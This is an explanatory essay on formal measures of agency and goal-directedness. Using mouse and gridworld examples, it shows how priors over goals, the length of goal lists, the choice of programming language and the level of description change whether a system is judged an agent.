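# How Numerical Measures of Agency Depend on Priors, Variables and Level of Description

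## What the measures compute and what the modeler must supply

In this literature, an agent is roughly a system that steers outcomes toward a goal. A measure of agency is a formula or algorithm that takes a record of a system's behavior and returns an assessment, such as that the system is probably an agent or that it pursues a certain goal only weakly. Every such measure also needs inputs that the observed behavior does not determine. Someone, usually called the modeler, has to supply these inputs, and each one is a modeler's choice.

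The standard example is a mouse in a gridworld, a small board on which a simulated creature moves from square to square. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), the mouse starts in the middle, with cheese to its left or right with equal probability. It observes where the cheese is, goes one way, and either gets the cheese or misses it. Suppose the mouse went toward the cheese in four of five runs. A person watching would probably say it was pursuing the cheese. Before a program can assess this from a log of the runs, someone must specify what counts as the mouse, what to record, which goals to consider, how well a cheese-seeking mouse should do, and what a mouse with no goal would do instead.

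### The basic terms

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. "Go toward the cheese with probability 0.8, whichever side it is on" is a policy, and so is choosing by coin toss. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, higher for those the system supposedly prefers. MacDermott and colleagues give the mouse +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The goal class is the set of utility functions allowed in a measure's explanation of the behavior.

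A utility function alone does not predict what a fallible mouse will do. The modeler must add a behavior model, a rule for what actions to expect from a system with a given goal. In this example, the rule is that a cheese-seeking mouse picks the better direction four times in five. The modeler also needs a baseline for comparison, which here is a mouse with no goal that picks its direction by coin toss.

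The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the record. For the cheese-seeker, four runs toward the cheese and one away have a likelihood of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or about 0.082. For the coin-tosser the figure is 0.5 multiplied by itself five times, about 0.031. A prior is the weight each hypothesis has before any behavior comes in, and the posterior is its weight afterwards. Bayes' rule leads from one to the other: multiply each prior by the matching likelihood, then rescale so that the results add up to one. With even priors,

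P(cheese-seeker | record) = (0.5 × 0.082) / (0.5 × 0.082 + 0.5 × 0.031) ≈ 0.72.

Many measures report evidence as the natural logarithm of a likelihood ratio, in units called nats. One nat corresponds to a ratio of about 2.72. The ratio here is 2.6, so the recorded runs provide 0.96 nats of evidence in favor of the cheese. Nats are convenient because they can be added across runs. Each run toward the cheese adds 0.47 nats, and the one run away subtracts 0.92.

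Some measures also require a causal graph, a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly affects. The mouse's graph has nodes for the side the cheese is on, the direction the mouse takes, and the outcome (whether the mouse gets the cheese). Arrows run from the cheese's side to the other two nodes, and from the direction to the outcome. The outcome is the target variable, the one over which the modeler defines the candidate goals.

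An intervention sets a variable directly, overriding its usual causes, as when an experimenter picks the mouse up and carries it left wherever the cheese is. An intervention can also change a rule of the world. In an example from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), the board is icy, so the mouse slips the wrong way one time in four, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse then gets the cheese with probability 0.70 if it heads right and 0.30 if it heads left. If the experimenter lowers 0.9 to 0.1, these two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has had the chance to learn of the change will head left. *Discovering Agents* bases its definition of an agent on this kind of adaptation.

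Coarse-graining merges several states in a detailed description into one. A camera might record the mouse's position to the millimeter, while the log of five runs records only "toward" or "away". Coarse-graining can also merge outcomes, so that "ate four grams, left the rind" becomes "got the cheese".

The five runs leave all of the following open.

| Modeler's choice | One option for the mouse | Another option |
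|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The animal | The animal together with the process that trained it |
| Variables | Side of the cheese, direction, outcome | The same, plus hunger and the position of a cat |
| Goal class | Wanting the cheese or avoiding it | Any preference over squares |
| Behavior model | Right four times in five | Fewer errors when the cheese is larger |
| Baseline | A coin toss | A habit of repeating the last move |
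| Prior | Even odds | One in a hundred for cheese-seeking |
| Grain | Toward or away | Position every second |

The modeler must also decide what the system's goal is. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask whether a mouse is after a particular piece of cheese or any piece, whether it wants to eat the cheese now or only claim it for later, and whether its real goal is just to stave off hunger. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system it describes.

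### The intentional stance

Most of the measures start from an idea in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971), which distinguished three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, we work out the move from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. From the design stance, we assume that the machine works as its designers intended and follow the program. From the intentional stance, we attribute information and goals to the machine and work out the most rational move. Only the intentional stance was workable for the best chess programs of the day. Dennett also gave the example of a mouse that sees a cat at one hole and cheese at another. Anyone can predict where the mouse will go without knowing anything about its training.

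In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes the procedure for predicting a thing's behavior. The predictor treats it as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe and want, given its place in the world and its purpose. The predictor then expects it to act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett counts any system as a believer in the fullest sense if this strategy reliably predicts much of its behavior.

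The trouble is that the strategy seems to work on everything. Dennett's own example is a lectern, which one can describe as believing that it stands at the center of the civilized world and wanting above all to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put. Dennett answers that it adds no predictive power, because we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

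In the formal measures, a goal hypothesis has to predict better than some goal-free alternative, and the measures differ in which alternative they use. MacDermott and colleagues use random action. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses "devices", systems described directly by a rule from inputs to outputs. The paper's informal examples, which come from Dennett, show what the comparison should deliver. Newton's laws directly give the parabola of a falling stone, while "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain it. The goal description has the advantage for the neural network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo, because "it wants to win at Go" is short and the mechanical description is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when the room is below the setting" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally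 simple.

Measures of agency give four kinds of result. Some indicate whether a system is an agent, such as the agent-device posterior of Orseau and colleagues, which is the probability that the behavior came from a goal-pursuing agent rather than a device. Others give a degree of goal pursuit. The maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) of MacDermott and colleagues, for instance, is how much better than chance a goal hypothesis predicts a policy, in nats. Others draw a boundary between the system's variables and its surroundings, for example by finding a Markov blanket, a set of variables whose values, once known, make the inside statistically independent of the outside. Others identify a preferred level of description, the coarse-graining on which some score, such as predictive power, is highest.

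### Why researchers test the measures on toy systems

Researchers run these programs on a three-square board to test the definitions. Everyone agrees in advance on how to classify a few simple cases, so a definition fails the test if a falling stone counts as an agent under it, or a planner counts as a device.

Good test cases target a particular weakness. Kenton and colleagues describe a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. A definition that considers only how well actual behavior serves a goal may count the rock as an agent, because it is optimal for reducing the flow of water. They exclude it because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. *Unsuccessful agents*, a wiki page on the theory of agents, gives the opposite case, a working utility maximizer in an environment where it cannot get what it values, and holds that a formal definition should still detect an agent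 there. Rajcic and Søgaard consider a mouse looking for cheese when the cheese has been removed. Every route is then equally good, so the mouse may behave exactly like one that wanders at random. A measure based only on behavior cannot then distinguish the two, so identifying the mouse that is looking for cheese requires looking inside the system or changing its surroundings.

Another advantage of small worlds is that experimenters can compute the optimal behavior. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports tests of the language model GPT-OSS-20B on a grid. The model reads a text version of the whole board and moves one square at a time toward a goal. Because nothing is hidden, standard algorithms give the optimal policy, and the experimenters don't have to guess what the model believes about squares it can't see. On a partly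 hidden board, a wrong turn might come from a false belief rather than a weak goal.

Failing such a test is more informative than passing it. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their measure may be intractable to compute in high-dimensional settings, so success on a small grid does not show that the measure will be usable in larger systems. A toy case also cannot refute a definition when people disagree about the right answer. Kenton and colleagues' definition does not count an installed thermostat as an agent, because it would behave the same way if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The definition does count the thermostat together with its designers as an agent, because they would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Whether this counts for or against the definition depends on what one already thought about thermostats. A toy system always lets the modeler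 change one choice, hold the others fixed and recompute the verdict.

### Three reasons for a verdict to depend on an input

If two researchers apply the same measure to the same five runs and get different verdicts because they supplied different inputs, the nature of their disagreement depends on what those inputs represent.

Two researchers may choose different priors because of a fact that they do not yet know. One assigns a low probability to the mouse seeking cheese because she suspects that it has just eaten, and the other has no such suspicion. They can check the feeding record or watch more runs. A modeler's choice can also reflect a scientific hypothesis. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) treats a system's goal as a set of good states that an observer imposes on it. A biologist studying an organism can use that set to represent a hypothesis about the organism's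 evolutionary history, which further study might show to be wrong.

An input may be a convention, such as the unit of evidence or the scale of a utility function. The log of five runs holds 0.96 nats of evidence, which equals 1.39 bits, and utilities of +2 and −2 describe the same taste for cheese as +1 and −1. A measure is defective if its verdict changes with a convention, and this defect is easy to introduce by accident. MacDermott and colleagues show this with a standard formula from inverse reinforcement learning, the field that infers goals from behavior. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, doubling every utility raises the average log-probability of its moves from −0.13 to −0.018, so the mouse appears more goal-directed even though only the units have changed. They designed MEG so that rescaling the utilities doesn't change the score.

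In other cases, the input may depend on the question being asked. When the observer in the good-regulator paper is an engineer and the system is a robot the engineer built, the set of good states is part of a specification, so no hidden fact about the robot could show it to be wrong. In Dennett's example of a chess computer, an opponent takes the intentional stance, a redesigner the design stance and a repairman the physical stance, and none of them contradicts the others. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in an essay on agency and causal models, imagine a Mr Jones whose sprinkler has broken. He now has no agency in a model that contains only his watering and his grass, but he may have plenty in a model that includes his walks around the garden.

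Statisticians face the same situation in cluster analysis, which sorts data into groups. Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, argues that which clusters count as true depends on the context and the purpose of the sorting. In his view, this does not make every sorting acceptable, since reality seems to force certain distinctions on us regardless of what we want. He asks researchers to state openly which requirements they chose.

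Each reason calls for a different response: finding out the fact, requiring that the convention make no difference, or stating the question. But the modeler can't tell from an input alone which reason applies. A prior that favors simple goals might express a guess about how the world is, a habit of notation, or an interest in explanations short enough to use. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that one can judge agency only relative to a frame, a full set of such choices, and they call the choices arbitrary. A choice of units is arbitrary, but a guess about whether the mouse has eaten is not, because it is right or wrong whoever makes it.

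## How the prior over goals decides between agent and device

The mouse calculation compared one goal with one coin toss, whereas the test that Orseau and colleagues designed compares a family of agents with a family of devices. Their test therefore needs prior odds between the two families and prior weights for the individual hypotheses within each. The weights are less conspicuous than the odds, but they can change the result much more.

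### The test step by step

The setting is a gridworld with walls and four fixed balloons, colored red, green, blue and magenta. The experimenters can steer a yellow triangle up, down, left or right along any path. A program then uses the path to compute the posterior probability that the triangle is an agent rather than a device.

In this test, a device's move depends on what lies in the square ahead (a wall, one of the four balloons, or nothing) and which way it last moved. That makes 6 × 4 = 24 contexts. A deterministic device is a table with one move for each context, and there are about 280 trillion such tables. Orseau and colleagues also include devices that respond to a context with fixed probabilities, and they give equal weight to every way of dividing the probability among the four moves. The prediction for "device" is a weighted average, or mixture, of all these devices' predictions.

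The average can be calculated by counting the earlier moves in the same context. On the first visit to a context, each of the four moves has probability 1/4. If the triangle keeps going left, the probability of left rises to 2/5 on the second visit, 3/6 on the third, and so on. Six left moves in six visits therefore have a joint probability of 1/84, compared with 1/4,096 if each move always had probability 1/4.

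On the agent side there are four candidate goals, one for each balloon. For each goal the program works out the best move or moves from every square, with a reward of 1 for reaching the balloon and 0 everywhere else. The agent takes a best move with probability 1 − ε and otherwise makes one of the remaining moves at random. Nobody knows the error rate ε in advance, so every value from 0 to 1 gets equal weight. If exactly one move is best at each step, a path of T moves, of which B are best, has the probability

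P(path | goal) = 1/(T + 1) × 1/C(T, B) × (1/3)^(T − B),

where C(T, B) is the number of ways to choose B moves out of T. Ten best moves out of ten have probability 1/11, and nine out of ten have 1/330. The die gives any ten moves a probability of about one in a million. The agent mixture averages these figures over the four balloons, with a weight of 1/4 each.

The last step is Bayes' rule with even prior odds. If M(agent) and M(device) are the probabilities that the two mixtures give to the path, then

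P(agent | path) = M(agent) / (M(agent) + M(device)).

The formula assumes that either the agent mixture or the device mixture accounts for the path. Orseau and colleagues call the result a subjective probability because it depends on the observer's biases and background knowledge.

They report each mixture's performance as a negative log likelihood in nats, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the mixture gave to the path. A lower figure means a better prediction. The last column below, calculated from the two before it, gives the prior odds against the favored description that would make the final probabilities equal.

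| Path | Device (nats) | Agent (nats) | Favored | Odds needed to cancel the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device | About 290 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Following the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device | At least 30 million to 1 |
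| Changing goal on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent | About 700 trillion to 1 |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The verdicts mostly match what a person would say on seeing the paths. The triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, but the test still classified it as an agent. Orseau and colleagues attribute this to how hard the balloon is to reach. They also remark that an observer might describe the wall-following triangle as wanting to avoid walls before noticing that a simple rule for turning at walls predicts the same path. But their list of goals contains only balloons, so avoiding walls had a prior weight of zero and the test never compared that goal with the rule.

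### The odds between the two families

In logarithms, Bayes' rule is an addition: the final log odds are the prior log odds plus the gap between the two mixtures. Prior odds of 100 to 1 are worth ln 100, or 4.6 nats. Only the random walk has a smaller gap than that, about 2.5 nats. (The paper's figures for the wall-following path disagree. The two likelihoods differ by 25.46 nats, while the posterior printed with them implies 17.24. Both are far above 4.6.)

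With equal prior odds on agent and device, the probability that a device produced the random walk is 0.92. An observer who thought agents were a hundred times as common as devices would instead put the probability of an agent at 0.89. For the direct path to the magenta balloon, an observer who started at 100 to 1 against an agent would still end up at 0.90 in favor of one. Two observers with quite different opinions about how common agents are would therefore agree on five of the six paths.

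Neither mixture predicts the random walk well. The paper lists how often each move followed each context, for 99 moves in all. A fair die would score 99 × ln 4 = 137.2 nats on them, which is better than the devices' 141.6 and the agents' 144.1. The fair die is itself one of the devices in the mixture, the one that makes all four moves equally likely in every context. The mixture does worse than the fair die because nearly all of its weight lies on devices that favor some moves over others, and the triangle favored none. The 0.92 therefore reflects only that the device family put a little less weight on wrong hypotheses than the agent family did, and isn't evidence that anyone found a mechanism.

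### Whether the goal may change

On one path, the triangle heads for one balloon but turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one, so no single goal explains the whole route. If each agent has one goal throughout, the agent mixture scores 92.14 nats and the devices score lower, at 64.49, so the verdict is "device" by 27.7 nats.

Orseau and colleagues also ran the test with a switching prior, under which the agent keeps its goal at step t with probability t/(t + 1) and otherwise draws a goal afresh from the list. The agent mixture then scored 30.30, and the test favored "agent" by 34.2 nats. The path, balloons and devices were unchanged, so the new prior over sequences of goals alone shifted the result by 62 nats toward "agent". That is more than thirteen times the 4.6 nats that correspond to odds of 100 to 1.

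Two things suggest that the designers had grounds for the switching prior beyond saving the verdict they wanted. People do change their minds partway along a route, and the designers cite psychological work to that effect, so the prior expresses a belief about agents in general. They also report that switching gives much the same result as not switching on the other five paths, so they could have used it throughout. When a path can be explained without a change of goal, the prior lowers its probability only slightly, because it treats such changes as rare. A change at step 50 lowers the log prior probability by about ln 51 + ln 4, or 5.3 nats, so it is worth including only if it improves the prediction of later moves by more than that.

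The agent hypothesis would be weaker if the prior did not penalize changes of goal. Suppose the triangle picked a new target balloon before every move. "Agent" would then mean only that each move goes toward some balloon, which predicts almost nothing on an open board with balloons on all sides. A looser definition of an agent covers more paths but gives each one a lower probability.

### How many goals are on the list

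The same thing happens when the list of goals gets longer. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that four balloons make a very short list, and they use equal weights as a simple choice for any finite list. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) restates the test with an arbitrary weight for each goal, which makes the effect of a longer list easy to see.

The following figures are calculated from the published scores and do not appear in either paper. On the direct path to the magenta balloon, the agent mixture leads by 6.85 nats. If the modeler adds more goals, none of which predicts the path well, and weights all N goals equally, each of the original four has a weight of 1/N instead of 1/4. The probability that the agent mixture gives to the path then falls by a factor of N/4, and its lead falls by ln(N/4) nats.

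| Goals on the list | Lead of "agent" (nats) | P(agent) with even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.85 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 3.63 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 1.33 | 0.79 |
| About 3,800 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | −0.97 | 0.27 |

The break-even point is 4 × e^6.85, or about 3,800 goals. A board of only 62 by 62 squares would supply enough goals if any square could be a target.

The effect of adding a goal depends on how well that goal predicts the path. A target one square away from the magenta balloon would predict almost the whole path, so adding it would hardly lower the agent's score. The score depends on the share of the prior that lies on goals that fit. "Agent" stays ahead as long as the magenta balloon, together with any goals that predict the path equally well, has more than about 0.03 percent of the total weight. An observer can therefore include a million goals and still reach the verdict "agent" if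 the weights sufficiently favour the goals that fit.

When the agent can switch goals, a long list of possible goals reduces its lead with each draw. On the path with one change of goal, the agent draws one goal at the start and another at the change, and each draw has to pick the right balloon out of N. The lead therefore falls by about 2 × ln(N/4). The 34.2-nat lead would reach zero at around 100 million goals, whereas the same lead for an agent with one fixed goal would reach zero at nearly three quadrillion.

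The loss does not grow with the length of the record. A mixture scores at most ln(1/w) worse than any one of its members, where w is that member's prior weight. For 10,000 equally weighted goals, the limit is 9.2 nats. Orseau and colleagues use the same inequality to argue that the effect of the prior soon vanishes as evidence comes in. If the triangle made a second direct run to the magenta balloon, from a starting point where the device's learned habits were no help, the two runs together would favor "agent" by about 7 nats even with 10,000 goals on the list. The number of goals therefore decides the result for short records but matters much less for long ones.

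The modeler can lower the agent's lead without limit by moving prior weight away from the magenta balloon. But putting all the weight on that balloon would raise the lead by at most ln 4, or 1.4 nats, because a mixture cannot score higher than its best member.

The weights on devices can be changed in the same way. The equal weights of Orseau and colleagues give a score of 4.4 nats for a context that comes up six times and always gets the same move. A modeler who expected devices to have almost fixed habits would choose weights that give about 1.4 nats, since only the first move would be a surprise. Three such contexts on a path would lower the device mixture's score by 9 nats, more than the agent's whole lead on the way to the magenta balloon.

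### Why spreading the weight counts against a hypothesis

Statisticians know this effect well from a simpler problem. A Bayes factor, the likelihood ratio of two hypotheses, depends on how each hypothesis distributes weight among its own possibilities. Many people still treat it as a summary of the data free of anyone's opinion because, as *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) explains, it equals the posterior odds divided by the prior odds and does not depend on the prior odds.

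Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes factor reversal paradox*, gives an example with 50 measurements that have a known standard deviation of 1. Their average lies two standard errors from zero, a result that an ordinary significance test would just count as significant. One hypothesis is that the true mean is exactly zero. The other is that it differs from zero, with a bell-shaped prior of width τ around zero for how large it might be. The Bayes factor in favor of zero is

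√(1 + k) × exp(−(z²/2) × k/(1 + k)), with k = nτ²,

where n is the number of measurements and z is the distance of their average from zero in standard errors. The exponential shows how much better a nonzero mean fits, and it levels off as τ grows. The square root is the penalty for spreading the prior over more and more values, and it never levels off. With τ = 0.8 the Bayes factor is 0.83, which slightly favors a nonzero mean. With τ = 1.5 it is 1.47, which slightly favors zero.

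Lovric proves that for every result significant at the 5 percent level, some prior width produces such a reversal, and concludes that Bayes factors are less objective than their advocates have said. The theorem is right, but the two analysts in the example differ by only 0.57 nats, and neither has more than faint evidence. At three standard errors, the prior width would have to exceed 12.7 to reverse the result, when the observed average is only 0.42. The width needed grows roughly as e^(z²/2), where z²/2 is the evidence in nats for the best-fitting mean. The number of goals needed to cancel a lead likewise grows exponentially with the size of the lead. A modeler can therefore easily reverse weak evidence by widening a prior, but reversing strong evidence requires a prior so wide that it would need to be justified.

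The effect is one form of the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox. In 1957 the statistician Dennis Lindley pointed out that a significance test can reject a hypothesis at the 5 percent level while a Bayesian analysis of the same large sample gives it a probability of 95 percent. Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, observes that the formula can also be read with the sample fixed and the prior under the alternative getting wider. The Bayesian analysis then eventually favors the hypothesis of exactly zero, whatever the data. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) traces the emphasis on this point to Maurice Bartlett, also writing in 1957.

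Robert does not find it paradoxical, because someone who is completely undecided about what the alternative predicts has no reason to choose it over a rival that makes a definite prediction. This seems right for agents too. "It wants something, but I have no idea what" gives no reason to expect the triangle to go one way rather than another. If the test returns "device" because the goal list was enormous, the triangle may still have a goal. The result shows only that an observer with so little idea of the possible goals would have done better to predict the path from habits.

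McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) show in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that if the list of goals is unlimited, any deterministic behavior is the only optimal one for some combination of a goal and a believed environment. To construct such a combination, they attribute to the system the belief that if it ever departs from what it actually does, it loses all chance of success. They note that this poses a challenge for the 2018 test, which one of them helped to design, because being optimal for some goal cannot distinguish agents from other systems.

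A prior that gives every goal equal weight does not meet that challenge. A path of 20 moves has 4^20, or about a trillion, possible sequences, and one can tailor a goal to each. If all the tailored goals have the same weight, every sequence has the same probability, and the agent hypothesis makes the same predictions as the fair die. Tailored goals then never provide evidence of agency, even when the behavior comes from a real agent. Identifying real agents requires a prior that favors some goals over others before any behavior is observed.

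### Where a prior over goals could come from

An observer who knows nothing about a system's goals may want a prior that expresses this ignorance. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses a "random agent", which maximizes a randomly generated utility function. Such a prior can still yield predictions when most goals call for the same move. Orseau and colleagues' triangle is a small example. As the triangle headed into a corridor, the program could rule out the magenta balloon as its goal but could not tell which of the other three it was heading for.

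Whether assuming a random goal helps predict a system's policy depends on the world it acts in. Xu and Rivera score a policy by how much more often it arises as the solution to a random reward function than as a random choice of moves. In worlds where each action led to next states with randomly chosen probabilities, they drew 10,000 reward functions and solved for the best policy each time. The policies were spread almost evenly, and the most common one turned up only one to three times, so assuming a random goal predicted the policy hardly better than assuming random moves. In more orderly worlds, where each action always has the same result in a given state and the system can always stay put, the optimal policies tended to avoid staying in one place and to pass through states with many possible next states. A simple classifier could use these features to tell them from random policies.

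Xu and Rivera also try a sparse prior, which gives rewards to only a few states, on the grounds that such goals are simpler. In one experiment they trained policies for a taxi that has to deliver a passenger. Their classifiers rated these policies as clearly the product of random rewards rather than random moves. But when comparing sparse rewards with rewards everywhere, the classifiers strongly favored rewards everywhere, although the taxi's real task has one large reward for the delivery. Xu and Rivera suspect that the sparse prior contains mostly goals whose reward a system can collect repeatedly, while the taxi delivers its passenger once. They regard these tests as inconclusive. If their explanation is correct, a policy with an obvious goal got a low score because the sparse prior contains few goals of that kind.

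Another problem with equal weights is that they depend on how the goals are counted. Replacing "reach the magenta balloon" with ten variants that differ only in what the triangle would do after arriving raises the magenta balloon's share from 1 in 4 to 10 in 13. The path is no better evidence than before, because the variants all predict the same moves.

People interpret one another with prior assumptions about what others want. In Dennett's procedure for working out what a person ought to want, the list begins with survival, freedom from pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment, and anyone who attributes a bizarre or harmful desire must give a special explanation. In Bayesian terms, this is a prior with most of its weight on a few familiar goals. Speech lets an observer attribute desires far more specific than those on the list. No one could tell from a diner's movements that he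 wants a two-egg mushroom omelet with French bread and half a bottle of chilled white Burgundy, but he can order it.

This procedure presupposes that the observer already knows roughly what goals such systems have, so the intentional stance works best on systems whose goals we could have guessed. We have this knowledge for people, and we know a good deal about mice from biology. We have no comparable knowledge for a large neural network trained in some new way, and its likely goals may be what the observer hoped to learn.

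In some settings a modeler can estimate the prior from data. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) had 100 people watch someone stack lettered blocks and guess which word was coming. Earlier versions of the task offered 5 to 20 candidate words, but this one allowed any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell, which gave 145 to 807 candidates. With equal weights, going from 20 words to 807 would lower the true word's log prior probability by 3.7 nats. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead based the weights on how common each word is in English, which makes the drop smaller for common words than for rare ones.

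Their model also shows how an observer can legitimately come up with a goal after seeing the behavior. It generates a few completions of the partial words on the table and discards those that would make the recent moves foolish. If "ink" is on the table, "pink" is a candidate, but not after the player has put a "t" on top of the "p". Each candidate keeps the prior weight of its word, because the calculation divides by the probability of having generated it. A goal invented to match the behavior, like the desires one could tailor to Dennett's lectern, therefore gets no more weight than it would have had beforehand. The model matched people's guesses somewhat better than a calculation over the full list did (an overlap of 0.33 to 0.36, against 0.31), and it came closest when it kept only two candidates at a time.

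Word frequencies are only a stand-in, because they measure how often people write a word, not how often players of this game choose it, and the experimenters deliberately included targets such as "chump" and "banish". *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024) comes closer to recording goals themselves. It describes a collection of games that people made up, translated into short programs that score a player's performance, and a model that generates new, similar goals. A modeler could use this kind of model's output as a prior over people's playful goals. That prior would be a claim about human beings, which more data could support or refute, and there would be little reason to trust it for a thermostat or a bacterium.

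When there are no statistics on the goals of similar systems, Orseau and colleagues suggest weighting each goal by the length of its shortest description, so that "reach the magenta balloon" gets more weight than any goal that takes a page to state. The modeler must first choose a language in which to write the descriptions.

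## Simplicity priors and the choice of programming language

When goals are weighted by the length of their descriptions, the modeler doesn't have to decide directly how likely the triangle is to want the magenta balloon. But the modeler still influences the prior by choosing the language, because the number of bits it takes to write down a goal depends on the language used.

### Description length as a prior

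A universal machine is a computer that can run any program, including programs that imitate other computers. Every general-purpose programming language defines one. If U is such a machine and its programs are strings of zeros and ones, the Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program that makes U print x:

K_U(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }.

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the example of a trillion zeros in a row, which have low complexity because a short loop can print them. A long string of coin tosses almost always has high complexity, because there are far more long strings than short programs. No algorithm can compute K_U for every string, so practical methods only approximate it.

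A simplicity prior gives a hypothesis of complexity K the weight 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves the weight. Ray Solomonoff's version, from 1964, counts every program that produces a record and not only the shortest. In effect, it feeds the machine coin tosses as its program. The prior probability of a record x is the probability that the output begins with x:

P_U(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p) over the shortest inputs p that make the output begin with x,

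where "shortest" means that no beginning of p would already do the same. Every computable hypothesis has some program and therefore some weight. If its program has k bits, Solomonoff's mixture predicts at most k bits worse than the hypothesis itself, however long the record grows.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, attributes the method's long-run success to this guarantee rather than to the preference for simplicity. He also describes a theorem showing that the set of priors obtained from all universal machines is the same as the set obtained by putting computable weights directly on the hypotheses. Choosing a machine is therefore another way for the modeler to choose the weights.

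### The invariance theorem

The usual defense of description length is the invariance theorem, which states that a change of machine changes the complexity of any string by at most a constant. The proof takes a few lines. Let U and V be two universal machines. Because V is universal, some program q makes it imitate U. If p is the shortest program for x on U, then q followed by p makes V print x, so

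K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + length of q.

Swapping the two machines gives a limit in the other direction. The translator q works for every x, so its length does not depend on x.

Suppose the translator takes 100 bits, about 13 characters of text. Translators between real programming languages are usually much longer. The mouse's five runs provide at most five bits of evidence against a coin toss, one per run, even if a hypothesis predicts every run with certainty. If a change of language made "it wants the cheese" 100 bits longer, the mouse would need 100 runs without an error to bring that hypothesis level with the coin toss. In nats, 100 bits are 69.3, about twice the largest lead that either side had in the gridworld tests. The triangle's direct path to the magenta balloon favored "agent" by only 6.85 nats. A language in which goals took ten more bits to state, but devices did not, would reverse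 that verdict.

Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, shows how large the constant in the invariance theorem can get. If s is the result of a million coin tosses, an ordinary universal machine gives it a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine could print s when its program is "0" and, when the program starts with "1", run the rest as the ordinary machine would. This machine is also universal, but it gives s a probability of at least one half. The theorem holds for these two machines with a constant of about a million bits.

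Sterkenburg explains why the theorem is weaker than it sounds. For any two fixed machines, the difference in complexity per symbol goes to zero as the sequence gets longer. But if we fix the sequence first, the difference "can be literally anything", depending on which two machines we then choose. An observer with one record of one system is in this second situation.

### Interpreters and the agent-device test

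Orseau and colleagues discuss a version of their test in which the devices are all computable input-output rules, weighted by program length. Some of these devices contain a planner. Let c be the length in bits of an interpreter, a program that reads the description of a goal, works out the best moves on the board and outputs the move probabilities of an agent with that goal. Putting the interpreter in front of a goal description of length l makes a device of length c + l, whose predictions are the same as the agent's. The device's weight is 2^(−c−l) and the goal's is 2^(−l). Adding up over all goals gives

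M(device) ≥ 2^(−c) × M(agent).

The agent's lead can therefore never exceed c bits. With even prior odds and a 10-bit interpreter, the probability of "agent" cannot rise above 0.999. In a language with a built-in planning command that takes one bit, the limit is two thirds, even if the triangle makes a thousand direct runs to the same balloon. The devices in the gridworld tests could not plan, so further runs could keep adding to the lead.

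One way to loosen this limit is to use the speed prior, a variant of Solomonoff's prior that also gives a program less weight the longer it runs. Planning takes time, so this prior lowers the weight of a device that contains a planner. For instance, dividing each program's weight by its number of steps would add a penalty of about 20 bits for a planner that needs a million steps.

But the agent hypothesis is still not penalized for planning. Its weight depends only on the description of the goal, not on the computation needed to find the best moves. Orseau and colleagues point out that everything may then look like an agent, provided that any device can also be represented as one. They suggest penalizing agents, for example by giving a goal of length l the weight 2^(−2l) instead of 2^(−l). For a 20-bit goal, the weight falls from about one in a million to about one in a trillion. This reduces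 the agent's log-weight by 13.9 nats, about twice its lead on the direct path to the magenta balloon. The theory doesn't determine the factor of two, so the modeler again sets the balance between agents and devices by hand.

### Legg-Hutter intelligence and the dogmatic prior

Legg and Hutter use the same kind of prior to measure how well a system achieves goals in general. An environment, in their sense, is a computable rule that takes in a system's actions and returns observations and rewards. If V(π, μ) is the total reward that policy π can expect in environment μ, which they cap at 1, the Legg-Hutter intelligence of π is

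Υ(π) = sum over all environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

A chess program scores low because chess is one fairly complex environment among many, and the program is useless in the others. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI scores highest. It starts from a universal prior over environments, updates it by Bayes' rule and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run it exactly. Legg and Hutter list objectivity among the measure's merits, though they acknowledge that changing the machine can change agents' relative scores.

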